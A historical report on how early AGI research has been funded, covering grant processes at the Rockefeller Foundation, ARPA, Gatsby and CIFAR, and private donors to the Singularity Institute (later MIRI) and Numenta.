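# How early AGI research has been financed, and how funders choose which approach to back

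## What an AGI project is and why it is hard to finance

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a machine that can do the full range of intellectual tasks a person can. Researchers have sought money to work towards AGI since 1955, when the organisers of a summer workshop at Dartmouth College applied to a foundation. They have usually needed funding long before they had anything to sell. The money has come from governments, foundations, rich individuals, investment funds and, later, large technology companies. Most of these funders could not judge the technical proposals they received. This report calls financing "early" if it reaches a project before the project has a product or revenue, so the term can apply to a laboratory founded in 2026 as well as to the Dartmouth workshop.

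### What counts as AGI

The ambition to build AGI is older than the term. According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), Mark Gubrud used the term in a 1997 paper. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, coined it independently in 2001, and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel used it as the title of a book.

The field still has no agreed definition of AGI. The common shorthand is "human-level", which *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) criticizes because people differ enormously in ability and schooling, and because there is no standard list of tasks or agreed way to add up the scores. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares AI with a well-educated adult and leaves out physical skill. OpenAI's founding charter instead defines AGI by performance on "most economically valuable work". *Artificial General Intelligence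 Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that this leaves open which tasks to include and how many of them count as "most".

*AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) compares two forecasts from 2026. The *State of AI Report* predicted AGI for 2027 without defining it. A panel of experts and experienced forecasters gave a median date of 2050, using a strict definition of AGI as a system that outperforms the top 10% of experts at 90% of non-physical tasks, for at most five times what a person costs. Some of that gap must come from the definition, but it is impossible to say how much because the *State of AI Report* gave none. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) notes that many definitions also come from the companies that build the systems. A funder who uses an applicant's definition lets the applicant set the standard by which it will be judged.

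### How an AGI project differs from other AI research

Most AI research looks for the best solution to one problem, such as finding tumours in scans, whereas an AGI project starts from intelligence as a whole. According to Wang's online guide to the field, *Artificial General Intelligence* (2007), such a project typically consists of a theory of intelligence in ordinary language, a mathematical or symbolic model of that theory, and a program that runs the model. Wang and Goertzel write in their *Introduction* to a collection on the theory of AGI that researchers work this way because most of them doubt that anyone can build a general system by combining special-purpose ones. They also warn that a mistake in the theory will show up in the finished project and that technical repairs rarely fix it. The theory, a few pages of prose written before any program exists, may therefore be the riskiest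 part of the work.

*2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) counted 72 active projects, about half of them in private companies. The largest had more than 100 times the staff of the smallest, many of which employed five people or fewer. The survey also found many projects that announced an AGI aim but showed no other sign of working on it. Whether a project adopts the AGI label is therefore weak evidence of whether it contributes to AGI. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson calls the division between AGI and "narrow" work arbitrary and points out that narrow goals, such as teaching a computer to play games, later helped to advance machine intelligence.

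### The approaches on offer

An approach is a technical route to AGI. Funders have mostly heard proposals for five, and many projects mix them.

With hand-coded knowledge, people write facts and rules in a formal language, and a program uses logic to draw conclusions from them. The best-known case is Cyc, which Doug Lenat founded in 1984 and whose team expected to enter at least a million facts about everyday life, science and society. Anyone can inspect such a system line by line, but it is not known how many lines common sense would take.

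A cognitive architecture is a design for a whole mind, with separate parts for functions such as memory, attention and planning. ACT-R, an architecture from Carnegie Mellon University, works largely by if-then rules. When several rules fit a situation, an equation estimates the benefits and drawbacks of each, and the program applies the one that scores best. Researchers compare the program's behaviour with that of people doing the same task. According to Wang, the difficulty with cognitive architectures is separating the mental functions cleanly and then getting them to work together.

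Brain modelling copies the brain because it is the only thing known to produce general intelligence. Some projects simulate neurons in detail, while others copy only the layout of the cortex. Much of the biology may be irrelevant or impossible to reproduce, and modellers have to guess which parts matter.

In reinforcement learning, a program acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts itself to get more of it. The approach has an unusually exact theory. Marcus Hutter's AIXI is a mathematical description of an agent that would choose the best action in any computable environment, given its past observations. No computer can run AIXI, so developers can only build approximations, which learn best where the reward is clear and failure has minor consequences, as in games.

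Deep learning trains large artificial neural networks on data. A network is a long chain of simple calculations with adjustable numbers, and training repeatedly adjusts those numbers to reduce the error. The designer specifies very little about how the mind works. Today's leading AI systems are built this way, usually with reinforcement learning added. As late as 2020, researchers disagreed about whether deep learning could lead to AGI. Fitzgerald and colleagues cite some who thought it could and others who thought it was fundamentally limited. Their count leaves out most deep-learning projects because there were so many that they would have far outnumbered the rest.

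Wang doubts that funding one approach to AGI also helps the others. The approaches aim at different things (the brain's structure, human behaviour, practical capability), and the best way to achieve one is usually a poor way to achieve another.

### Four obstacles

A project that starts from a design for a whole mind may have nothing to sell until most of the parts work together, whereas a company developing a program to read scans can sell it as soon as it reads them well. The project can sell by-products in the meantime, but this takes staff away from the main task. A longer wait also raises the payout that investors need. An investor who requires 25% a year needs about nine times the original stake after ten years, and about 87 times after twenty. Deep learning has eased this problem because its intermediate systems turned out to be saleable, but a funder could not have counted on that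 at the start.

AGI researchers have no agreed measure of partial progress, though they can at least imagine tests for a finished system, such as a robot earning a university degree. Goertzel and Wigmore (2011) offer an explanation in *Why is evaluating partial progress toward human-level AGI so hard?* Suppose that a general mind needs ten components. With all ten it matches a person, with eight it is badly impaired, and with six it can hardly do anything. Suppose also that, for any single task, someone can write a simple special-purpose program that beats the six-component system. The unfinished mind will then lose to a special-purpose program on every intermediate test and look like a failure.

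If they are right, a funder learns very little from a demonstration. To update the odds that a design is sound, the funder multiplies them by the chance that a sound design would produce the observed result, divided by the chance that an unsound one would. If a sound but half-built system and a hopeless one would each disappoint nineteen times in twenty, a disappointing result gives a ratio of 1 and the odds don't change.

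The argument is convenient for researchers with few results, and Goertzel and Wigmore expected readers to be suspicious of it. They wrote that they would love a rigorous test to persuade sceptics and funding sources, and admitted that they had proved nothing. Deep learning has since behaved quite differently from their ten-part mind, since incomplete systems have done useful things and later ones have done more. That counts against the conjecture as a general law, but the conjecture may still hold for designed architectures, the kind Goertzel and Wigmore were building.

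Measures of general intelligence tend to assume a theory of what intelligence is. *Artificial general intelligence through recursive data compression and grounded reasoning* (2015) proposes to score a program by how complex a problem it can solve in data compression, which makes sense only if intelligence is fundamentally compression. Broader tests have to weight different abilities, and the choice of weights can change which system ranks first. Hendrycks and colleagues chose ten mental abilities and gave each 10% of the total. GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, scored 27%, and its successor GPT-5 scored 57% in 2025, with zero for storing new long-term memories. Adding up the points assumes that each ability contributes separately, which Goertzel and Wigmore deny. Burnell and colleagues also list ten faculties, though not the same ten, and prefer to compare a system's profile across them with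 a sample of adults rather than rely on a single total. The more basic problem for early financing is that both schemes require a running system, so funders cannot use them to assess an applicant who has only a design.

**Experts disagree on whether AGI is possible.** In October 2026 the news site Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers who had published or contributed to work on AI. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), 22.3% answered that AGI already exists and 3.9% that nobody can build it. Of all respondents, 52.4% thought a fundamental breakthrough was necessary, while 19.4% thought current methods were sufficient. The sample is small, but everyone was given the same definition of AGI, so they disagree about more than what the term means.

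The doubts also call for different responses. Wang lists several that he and Goertzel felt they had to answer in print after a 2006 workshop, including that AGI is impossible, that it is too early to work on it, and that special-purpose systems do better. A funder who believes AGI is impossible should never fund it. One who thinks it is too early should wait and ask again, and one who prefers special-purpose systems should fund those. A funder who is told only that "experts are sceptical" cannot tell which response is appropriate. Such advice can also become outdated within the term of a single grant. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that its panel raised its expectations of AI's impact between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026.

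**Benefits and harms that fall mostly on others.** A working AGI could speed up medicine and science for people who did not help fund it, and its owner would collect only part of that value. More than half of the projects in the survey by Fitzgerald and colleagues stated humanitarian goals, which may attract a donor (a funder who expects no financial return) but give an investor little reason to invest. Harms can also fall on people outside the project. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 62% chance to an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050.

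Investors put in less than is best for society when other people share the benefits, and more when other people bear the harms. There is no reason to expect these two errors to cancel out. Fitzgerald and colleagues also describe a game-theoretic analysis of a race to AGI, in which each project gains by skimping on safety and the danger grows with the number of projects. On that analysis, even well-meant funding can do damage by adding another project to the race. This matters most to funders who support AI work because they fear what badly built AI would do.

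### Where the money comes from

Investors buy shares, each of which is a portion of a company's ownership. A young company sells new shares in separate sales called rounds, starting with the seed round and Series A. The company's valuation is the price of one share multiplied by the number of shares. If investors pay $5 million for new shares in a company that both sides value at $20 million beforehand, its valuation becomes $25 million and the new investors own a fifth of it. Later rounds create more shares and reduce that fraction. For a company without revenue, a valuation reflects what some buyer agreed to pay and does not measure technical progress.

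Venture capital is money from a fund that buys shares in young companies and must return cash to its own investors within about ten years. A family office is a private firm that manages one rich family's money, including its gifts and investments. The amounts below are order-of-magnitude estimates for early projects, and some well-known cases fall far outside them.

| Source | What the funder wants back | How long it can wait | Who decides | Typical amount |
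|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grant from an agency or foundation | Published results and reports; no share of profits | One to five years per award, sometimes renewed | Programme staff, usually with academic reviewers | $100,000 to a few million |
| Gift from an individual | Progress on a cause; no financial return | As long as the donor stays interested | The donor, often after informal advice | Thousands to tens of millions |
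| Family office | A return, a social purpose, or both | Decades if the family wishes | The family and a small staff | $100,000 to tens of millions |
| Venture capital | Cash from selling the shares at many times their cost | About ten years | The fund's partners | $1–5 million at seed, $10–20 million at Series A; far more for a few recent AI laboratories |
| Corporate parent | Technology, staff and products for its own business | Years, subject to each budget and change of leadership | Senior executives | Millions to billions a year |

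Any of the decision-makers in the table may be unable to understand the design. Programme staff can routinely consult reviewers, but a rich donor may have only a friend who once studied computer science. All of them end up relying on some deference, which means following an adviser's judgement because they cannot check the matter themselves.

Funders can get different answers depending on whom they ask. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 leading researchers and found the academics more sceptical of explosive growth than the staff of the leading AI companies. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of results and found that AI experts had expected slower progress than occurred, while company leaders had been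 only a little too optimistic. But those leaders were forecasting progress on an approach that already worked. A founder with an untried design may sound just as confident, and knows the work best but also needs the money. An independent expert has less to gain if the project is funded, but may have spent a career on a rival approach.

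## Grants from foundations and governments

Grants suit AGI projects because the funder does not expect a profit. But at most agencies and foundations, grants go through five steps (proposal, review, award, report and renewal), and an unusual project can fail at any of them.

### The grant process

The applicant writes a proposal describing the work, the people and the cost, and sends it to the division of the foundation or agency that covers the subject. There may be no such division for a new subject. The Rockefeller Foundation's *Annual Report, 1956* (1956) lists divisions for medicine, biology, agriculture, the social sciences and the humanities, but none for computing or mathematics. The foundation filed that year's grant to a computing centre at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) under social sciences.

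Some applicants get round this by describing their work as something else. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks led to deep learning, left Britain in 1982 because he saw almost no chance there of simply studying how the brain computes. "You had to pretend to be doing something else," he told the journalist Hague in 1998.

Next, the funder's staff usually ask several academics to review the proposal. An unusual project is most likely to fail at this stage, because majority voting amplifies the reviewers' preference for familiar work. Suppose five reviewers vote independently and the majority decides. If each has a 70% chance of liking a familiar proposal, it passes 84% of the time. If each has a 20% chance of liking an unusual one, it passes 6% of the time. A single official with the same tastes would approve the familiar proposal 70% of the time and the unusual one 20% of the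 time. An applicant who could take the unusual proposal to four such officials in turn would have a 59% chance of at least one approval.

The arithmetic is the same whether or not the unusual proposal is good, so the lone official also approves more bad ideas. Real reviewers often have similar training and talk to each other, which makes their votes less independent and the effect smaller. Experiments have tested the separate question of whether reviewers prefer familiar work.

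The award may be smaller than the request, and it usually requires the applicant to write reports. When the money runs out, the funder compares the results with the original promises and decides whether to renew. A project with no agreed measure of partial progress will struggle to get renewed, even if everyone liked the idea at the start.

### The Dartmouth grant

In February 1955 John McCarthy, an assistant professor of mathematics at Dartmouth College, asked the Rockefeller Foundation to pay for a summer seminar of about ten people on thinking machines. His ally Claude Shannon of Bell Laboratories, the founder of information theory, had written a book with Warren Weaver, a mathematician and senior officer at the foundation.

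Solomonoff's *Ray Solomonoff and the Dartmouth Summer Research Project in Artificial Intelligence, 1956* traces the application through the foundation's file. In June McCarthy and Shannon met Robert Morison, the director of biological and medical research, who was very unsure that the foundation would fund anything so visionary. Weaver was also sceptical at first, according to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a history of American government support for computing. Morison pressed McCarthy and Shannon to invite a wider range of people. They brought in Marvin Minsky of Harvard and Nathaniel Rochester of IBM, and the four sent a full proposal on 2 September.

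*A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955) was short and ambitious. It started from the conjecture that people can describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. It listed seven topics, including language, neural networks, self-improvement and creativity. McCarthy and his colleagues expected a significant advance on at least one problem in a single summer, but did not say how anyone would recognise it. They budgeted $13,500 for two months, including $1,200 in salary for each academic, while Bell Laboratories and IBM would pay their own staff.

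The proposal also introduced the name "artificial intelligence", which Communications of the ACM's *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* describes as a brand invented to win this funding. McCarthy instead remembered choosing the name to state the aim openly. He and Shannon had recently given a collection of papers a deliberately modest title, and he had found many of the contributions pedestrian.

Morison replied on 30 November, offering $7,500 for five weeks. In the part of his letter published by the Rockefeller Archive Center, he hoped McCarthy would not find the foundation "overcautious", but said his colleagues found "mathematical models for thought" hard to grasp clearly, however challenging the field might prove in the long run. They were willing to make "a modest gamble for exploring a new approach" but hesitated to risk a substantial sum. Weaver, who understood applied mathematics far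 better than most of them, had given the proposal only restrained support and left the decision on the first AI grant to Morison, a doctor of medicine.

McCarthy had asked for roughly $1,550 a week, and Morison offered $1,500 a week for a shorter period. This was sensible for someone in his position, because it limited the possible loss without requiring him to judge any of the seven topics. It resembles staged funding, in which a funder pays for a small first step and decides on the rest after seeing the result. But the foundation never became a major funder of the field. The Archive Center calls Dartmouth the high point of the foundation's support for computer science, because military and corporate money soon made its help less necessary.

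The workshop fell short of its proposal. McCarthy (1987), in *The Dartmouth Conference*, recalled that some invited people never came and nearly all the others made short visits, at partly different times. He also recalled that the group did no real joint work and wrote no report. He was writing from memory and misremembered the funding request as $15,000, but notes from the time support his account of attendance. According to Solomonoff, only three people stayed throughout, and between three and about eight came to a typical session.

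The timing of the grant seems to have hurt the workshop more than the reduction from $13,500 to $7,500. McCarthy blamed the timing because the money came in December, when most of the people he wanted already had summer plans, and he thought in hindsight that he should have aimed for 1957. The full amount would have arrived just as late. He also doubted that the group had spent even the $7,500, and the notes show that the workshop ran for about eight weeks, although the award was for five.

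The best work presented at the Dartmouth workshop also owed nothing to the Rockefeller Foundation. It was a program that proved theorems in logic, which Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had developed with Air Force money. The foundation's grant did give the field a name and some standing. When McCarthy and Minsky asked MIT for an AI laboratory in 1958, they met with enthusiasm, though McCarthy would once have expected incomprehension. That was a very good result for $7,500, or about $90,000 in today's money, but Morison could hardly have made it a condition of the award.

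### ARPA and block funding

AI research was small in scale until the US Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) opened a computing office in 1962. The office had an initial budget of $10 million a year, according to History of Information's *Licklider at the Information Processing Techniques Office*, and $15 million in 1965. AI was not an obvious choice for funding. IBM had employed several of the field's pioneers, but an internal report there in about 1960 argued strongly against broad support for AI.

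The psychologist J.C.R. Licklider, first director of ARPA's Information Processing Techniques Office, practised block funding, which means paying a laboratory for several years and letting it choose its own projects. According to the National Research Council, he could do this within ordinary government rules because the office could accept uninvited proposals, award contracts without competition and commit money several years ahead, and some of its money had no deadline for spending. Licklider's superior was busy with missile defence and mostly left him alone. In effect, Licklider did the job of a review panel himself, and the laboratories rarely had to apply for renewal.

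The largest early example was Project MAC at MIT, which covered shared computing as well as AI. *This week in The History of AI* dates the first grant, of $2.2 million, to June 1963. The National Research Council puts the annual budget at $2.3 million and says that about a third went to AI, with few specific objectives. That is roughly $770,000 a year, about a hundred times the Dartmouth grant. For ten to fifteen years, McCarthy, Minsky and Newell could work with almost no pressure to produce applications.

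ARPA often gave larger contracts to researchers who had shown promise on small ones from the Office of Naval Research. But it drew on a small circle of people. Licklider picked his own successor, Ivan Sutherland, whom he had met when Sutherland was a graduate student at MIT, and a later director also came from MIT. Licklider himself directed Project MAC from 1967 to 1970 (Kita, 2003, *J.C.R. Licklider's Vision for the IPTO*). Most of the AI money went to four institutions: MIT, Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and the Stanford Research Institute. Researchers elsewhere could apply to other agencies, but those had much less to give. ARPA's system was more likely to miss people whom the director and his friends had never met than to reject ideas that most experts disliked, as panels tend to do.

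The agency's work on speech shows that a strong director could fund a project against expert advice. In 1971 Lawrence Roberts, then head of the office, committed $3 million a year for five years to developing programs that could understand continuous speech, although a National Academy of Sciences committee had advised against it. By Roberts's account, the committee's chairman thought the task impossible. Roberts wanted a system that could handle 10,000 words from any speaker, but his own advisers persuaded him to aim for 1,000 words, a few speakers and a quiet room. The project later failed to win renewal.

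Five years later a Carnegie Mellon program called HARPY came close to the target and may have beaten it. Nobody could say which, because ARPA and the researchers had not settled the details of the test at the outset. Some of the agency's managers thought the research programme had failed, and ARPA cancelled the planned second five years.

The most useful result came from James and Janet Baker, two graduate students at Carnegie Mellon whose approach differed from that of the rest of the field. They ignored grammar and meaning and relied on the statistics of which words tend to follow which. Their approach soon outperformed its rivals. Their company, Dragon Systems, released a dictation program with a vocabulary of 23,000 words in 1997, 21 years too late to be considered in a 1976 renewal decision.

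When ARPA resumed funding speech research in 1984, its managers agreed on the tests with researchers beforehand and ran them every year. Successful techniques then spread quickly among the groups. The National Research Council adds that the annual tests may have narrowed the range of approaches, since every group could see which approach was winning. A funder that uses such tests can make renewal fairer but lose some of the variety that had benefited the Bakers.

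Block funding also depended on politics. In 1969 Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which limited the Defense Department to research of direct and apparent military use. ARPA's managers began to ask for interim reports and tangible results, and in 1973 Britain's sceptical Lighthill report added to the pressure. MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon still received nearly as much money, but with more conditions. By 1975 ARPA was unwilling to spend heavily on McCarthy's research into formal reasoning, because officials saw little use for it in defence.

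### Two long commitments to neural networks

The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) and Britain's Gatsby Charitable Foundation supported Hinton's work on neural networks when few other funders wanted to. CIFAR draws on public and private money, and the researchers it supports keep their university posts. In 1987 it offered Hinton a fellowship, and he has told CIFAR that the offer was part of the reason he moved to Canada.

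Gatsby, the charity of the businessman David Sainsbury, brought Hinton back to Britain. Hinde (1998), in *Pounds 10m centre to unlock brain's secrets*, reported that it was giving £10 million over ten years for a new unit at University College London. Hinton would lead the unit, and three other researchers had already agreed to join. Hague reported that the team would be free of pressure to produce short-term applications. This mattered to Hinton because he thought private money often brought more of that pressure than ordinary university funding did.

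Times Higher Education reported that the unit would employ 100 scientists, but neuroinf.pl's *Gatsby Computational Neuroscience Unit* listed only 26 people in 2005, including students and support staff. For a group that size, £1 million a year comes to about £38,000 per person. By then Hinton had returned to Toronto and Peter Dayan, one of the original recruits, was director. The Gatsby Foundation's *Gatsby Computational Neuroscience Unit* describes reviews every five years, the fourth of them in 2021. These reviews also provide academic oversight, but the reviewers assess a working group with results, which is easier than assessing an untried idea.

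The unit's stated aim was to build realistic models of how the brain computes, and nobody involved thought of the funding as paying for AGI. Hinton told Hague that very intelligent machines were highly likely but probably hundreds of years away. About a decade later, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg met at the unit, and in 2010 they founded DeepMind with Mustafa Suleyman. Gatsby deserves credit for gathering able people around a neglected subject, but it could not have foreseen that the two would meet there.

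CIFAR made its larger commitment in 2004, after Hinton's return. Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, David Fleet and others proposed a programme called Neural Computation and Adaptive Perception to work out how the brain learns to interpret what it sees, and to build machines that learn in similar ways (Sandusky, 2024, *Long-time CIFAR Fellow Geoffrey Hinton awarded 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics*). CIFAR accepted, and Hinton led the programme for ten years. Yann LeCun, another early member, later shared the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, with Hinton and Bengio for deep learning.

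CIFAR's programme was cheap. *AI in Canada*, an anonymous online history, puts its cost at roughly C$1 million a year, which is at best a rough guide. If that is about right, the programme spent C$10 million over ten years, spread over a dozen or more professors in several countries. This was enough to pay for meetings and a summer school, but not for the professors' laboratories. The summer school took 28 students in 2005 and helped to bring new people into a field that many scientists had written off. Universities and other agencies paid for most of the research, so the programme does not show that C$1 million a year can sustain an approach by itself.

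### Whether the design of the grant made the difference

| Funder | Sum | Commitment | How the funder chose | Renewal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rockefeller Foundation, 1955 | $7,500 | Five weeks | One officer judged a written proposal | None |
| ARPA, Project MAC, from 1963 | About $2.3 million a year, a third of it for AI | Several years | The office director picked laboratories he trusted | At the director's discretion |
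| Gatsby, 1998 | £10 million | Ten years | The foundation backed a named leader and team | Review every five years |
| CIFAR, 2004 | Roughly C$1 million a year | Five years | The institute accepted a proposal from a group it partly knew | Decision every five years |

ARPA, Gatsby and CIFAR all backed particular people and let them decide much of the work. They also promised money for years and set aims broad enough that a researcher could change methods without breaking a promise. This would help unfashionable research because a funder can recognise an able scientist more easily than a correct theory of intelligence, and a long commitment means the scientist faces fewer renewals before the theory has had time to produce results.

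However, three cases cannot establish that. Even if long, loose grants make no difference to success, three successes picked at random will all have them 51% of the time if four in five ambitious research programmes have such grants. If only one in five does, the chance is less than 1%. Finding out which figure is closer would require a list of similar programmes that failed, and people rarely publish histories of failed programmes. Renewal is also weak evidence of success, since CIFAR renews most of its programmes at least once, according to Research Money's *CIFAR adds four new programs to portfolio of international research teams*.

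The Gatsby and CIFAR cases also overlap because Hinton led both the unit and the programme, so the two funders may simply have found the same exceptional person. ARPA's record shows that patient funding does not ensure that researchers pursue the right approach. Its block funding built up AI as a discipline and gave researchers time, but much of the money supported hand-coded logic and rules rather than neural networks.

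The Dartmouth grant is a partial counterexample, because it funded unfashionable work even though the sum was small, the term was short and the officer was sceptical. Morison and Licklider had very different budgets and opinions of AI, but both could approve a project without winning a vote. That freedom may matter more than the length of the grant, at least for getting an odd project started. It also makes funding depend heavily on one person's judgement, and Morison's letter is unusual in admitting how little he had to base his decision on.

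## Gifts from wealthy individuals and family offices

Wealthy individuals can back an unusual project without winning a vote or answering to a superior afterwards. Their gifts funded some of the first organisations that openly set out to build AGI. The money can arrive within weeks of a first meeting, but it can stop just as quickly because it depends on one person's interest and fortune.

### How the money moves and how it stops

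A gift usually starts with a personal introduction, so living near wealthy people helps. The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small American charity that hoped to build a safe AGI, moved from Atlanta to the San Francisco Bay Area in February 2005. Ten months later it was raising money with the help of Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal and the first outside investor in Facebook. In September 2007 Thiel, by then an adviser to the institute, opened its annual conference with a party for about 100 guests at his San Francisco home, according to Reason's *'Technology Is at the Center'*. A researcher at such a party could meet several possible donors in one evening without writing a proposal.

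The donor then decides, perhaps after asking a friend or the small staff of a foundation or family office. The reasons may have little to do with technical merit. Peter Thiel designs his gifts to make a point, according to Fortune's *Peter Thiel's contrarian strategy* (2014). Charitable foundations rarely give money to businesses, but his had by then funded 19 young companies in two years, including $350,000 to one that grew leather from animal cells.

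Donors attach few conditions to these gifts. The most common is matching, in which the donor promises to give a dollar for each dollar others give, up to a limit. Thiel's first recorded support for the institute was a match of up to $100,000, and the institute raised enough between December 2005 and February 2006 to claim all of it. The match capped Thiel's contribution and made it depend on how much others gave, so it tested the institute's fundraising rather than its research.

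Tax rules affect the timing and form of gifts. American donors can deduct gifts to a registered charity from their taxable income, so a new group has good reason to register before it asks for money. The Singularity Institute's founders set it up in July 2000 and began accepting donations in April 2001, when they announced its tax-exempt status in the Foresight Institute's *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*.

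A donor who loses interest can stop paying, and the recipient has no renewal panel to appeal to. Donors also sometimes stop because they can no longer afford a project they still like, or because the recipient has changed direction and they do not want to fund the new work.

A gift in cryptocurrency can rise or fall sharply in value after it is made. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the telephone service Skype, told Kahn (2020), in *He's worried A.I. may destroy humanity*, that he kept most of his wealth in cryptocurrency and gave it away in that form to avoid capital gains tax. In January 2018 he gave the London company Faculty 350 units of Ether, then worth about $434,000, for work on making AI safer. By the end of that year, Ether had lost roughly nine tenths of that value. Tallinn also gave Faculty Bitcoin in March 2020, and its price rose steeply over the following months. A recipient can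 avoid the risk of a fall by selling at once, but a donor whose own fortune has shrunk may still give less the next year.

### The Singularity Institute and its donors

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI, founded the institute with Brian and Sabine Atkins, internet entrepreneurs who provided its first funding. They planned to create a "seed AI", a program that could understand its own design and improve it, with each version better able to make the next. They also wanted it to be "friendly", meaning its goals would be benevolent towards people.

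The Atkinses funded very little besides Yudkowsky. The institute's tax filings for 2002 to 2004 record grants to him for his research. Its one engineering project, a programming language called Flare, started in July 2001 and ended in 2003 without a finished product. The institute, which renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013, does not include the couple in its donor list, *Top Contributors*. The list covers only people who gave at least $5,000 and wanted recognition, so it is uncertain how much the Atkinses gave in total.

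Thiel joined the institute's board of advisers in February 2006, and he or his foundation supported it until 2015. MIRI puts the Thiel Foundation's total at $1,627,000, or roughly $160,000 a year. In February 2011, the institute's staff told GiveWell (2011), an organisation that evaluates charities, that its four full-time employees earned about $226,000 a year between them and that a programme for visiting fellows cost about $15,000 a month. At those rates, the foundation's total would have covered salaries and fellows for about four years. The same total is about a sixth of 1% of a billion-dollar fortune, so a donor that wealthy can easily give it and easily stop monitoring how it is used.

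Donors who wanted to check the institute could most easily check its accounts. One prospective donor reviewed its tax filings for 2002 to 2009, published the results in *SIAI*, and concluded that a donation was worthwhile. Such a review can show where the money went, but it provides little evidence about whether a seed AI would work. GiveWell instead examined the institute's case for donations and, in *Singularity Summit* (2010), did not consider it a strong opportunity.

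Tallinn became a donor in December 2010, when he and the entrepreneur Edwin Evans offered to match gifts of up to $125,000. MIRI credits Tallinn with $1,631,447, which is $4,447 more than the Thiel Foundation. However, the totals for current donors include matching funds that their gifts brought in. MIRI also lists $3,372,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes much of Tallinn's charitable money.

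During these years the institute gradually gave up trying to build AGI. American charities have to state their purpose on their tax forms, and Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* collects the institute's successive statements.

| Years | Stated purpose, shortened | Leading individual donors |
|---|---|---|
| 2000–2006 | Create a friendly, self-improving AI | Brian and Sabine Atkins, then Thiel |
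| 2007–2009 | Develop safe, self-modifying AGI and foster a research community | Thiel |
| 2010–2012 | Develop the theory of safe, self-improving AI, support research on safe AGI and improve humanity's chance of survival | Thiel and Tallinn |
| 2013–2015 | Ensure that smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive impact, and build it only "as necessary" | Thiel and Tallinn |

In 2008 the institute made one more attempt to support a working system, with a grant to start OpenCog, an open-source cognitive architecture led by Ben Goertzel, then the institute's director of research. He stepped down in 2010, after the institute's leadership had changed and lost interest in OpenCog. The institute sold its conference in late 2012. In 2013 it took its present name and announced that it would focus on the mathematics of friendly AI.

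Thiel has since described this change as something close to a betrayal of the original idea. At Stanford in November 2022 he said he had realised around 2015 that the institute's people no longer seemed to be working very hard on AGI. He repeated the complaint at the Oxford Union two months later, in a passage transcribed in *Peter Thiel's second thoughts about funding Eliezer Yudkowsky and friends* (2023). He called the early institute's outlook "accelerationist" and "utopian", and said it had turned into "some kind of escapist Burning Man camp". He also read out a 2022 post in which Yudkowsky wrote that humanity would not manage to make advanced AI safe, and treated it as confirmation that the institute had become Luddite.

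Thiel was right that the institute had stopped trying to build AGI, but "accelerationist" is a less accurate description of what he had funded. When the institute announced its charitable status in 2001, it was already studying friendly AI and urging other AI projects to take it up. Thiel himself recalled in Oxford that people then expected to work hard on making the machine friendly. The institute's stated purpose also changed three times in public filings while he was a donor, and he kept supporting it for two years after the 2013 announcement. He may not have been following the institute closely, or he may have minded the changes less at the time than he did later.

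Thiel's later statements were also part of a wider political argument about whether technology moves too slowly. Gizmodo's *Peter Thiel thinks the Antichrist is someone like this AI doomer* reports that in September 2025 he told an audience that the modern Antichrist would be a Luddite who wants to stop all science, someone like Yudkowsky or the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg. These statements are better evidence of why he would not fund MIRI again than of what he had in mind in 2005.

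The lack of conditions was very valuable to the institute because, within a few years of founding it, Yudkowsky had come to believe that a superintelligent machine might not share human morality. A grant with fixed milestones for a seed AI would have required him either to keep building something he thought dangerous or to return the money. But the lack of conditions also meant that the institute could change direction without consulting Thiel, who ended up paying for work he did not want.

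MIRI found new donors to replace Thiel, but their gifts have not provided a steady income. Its largest named donor is the foundation Open Philanthropy, which has given $15.9 million. An anonymous investor in Ethereum, the network that uses Ether, gave in 2018 and 2021 and has probably given more in total, since MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* lists that investor first and the other donors roughly in order of size. MIRI's revenue fell from $25.6 million in 2021 to $1.53 million in 2024, when it spent $6.51 million, according to ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*. Its net assets of about $15 million could cover that gap for three years. Another anonymous Ethereum investor made a large gift in 2026.

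### Patrons who run the research themselves

A rich person with a theory of intelligence can hire researchers to pursue it, which removes the kind of misunderstanding Thiel complained of. The person who chose the approach then also decides whether to continue it.

Jeff Hawkins, who made his fortune from the Palm handheld computer, chose to fund brain modelling. He founded a neuroscience institute in 2002 and the company Numenta in 2005. He thought the whole cortex, the brain's outer layer, learns by one basic method. He and his co-founder Dileep George developed a theory called Hierarchical Temporal Memory, in which layers of a network learn which patterns tend to follow which and predict what comes next. As a private company, Numenta does not have to publish how much Hawkins put in. Work on the current version of his theory has moved to the Thousand Brains Project, a nonprofit that shares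 its code and has also received money from the Gates Foundation.

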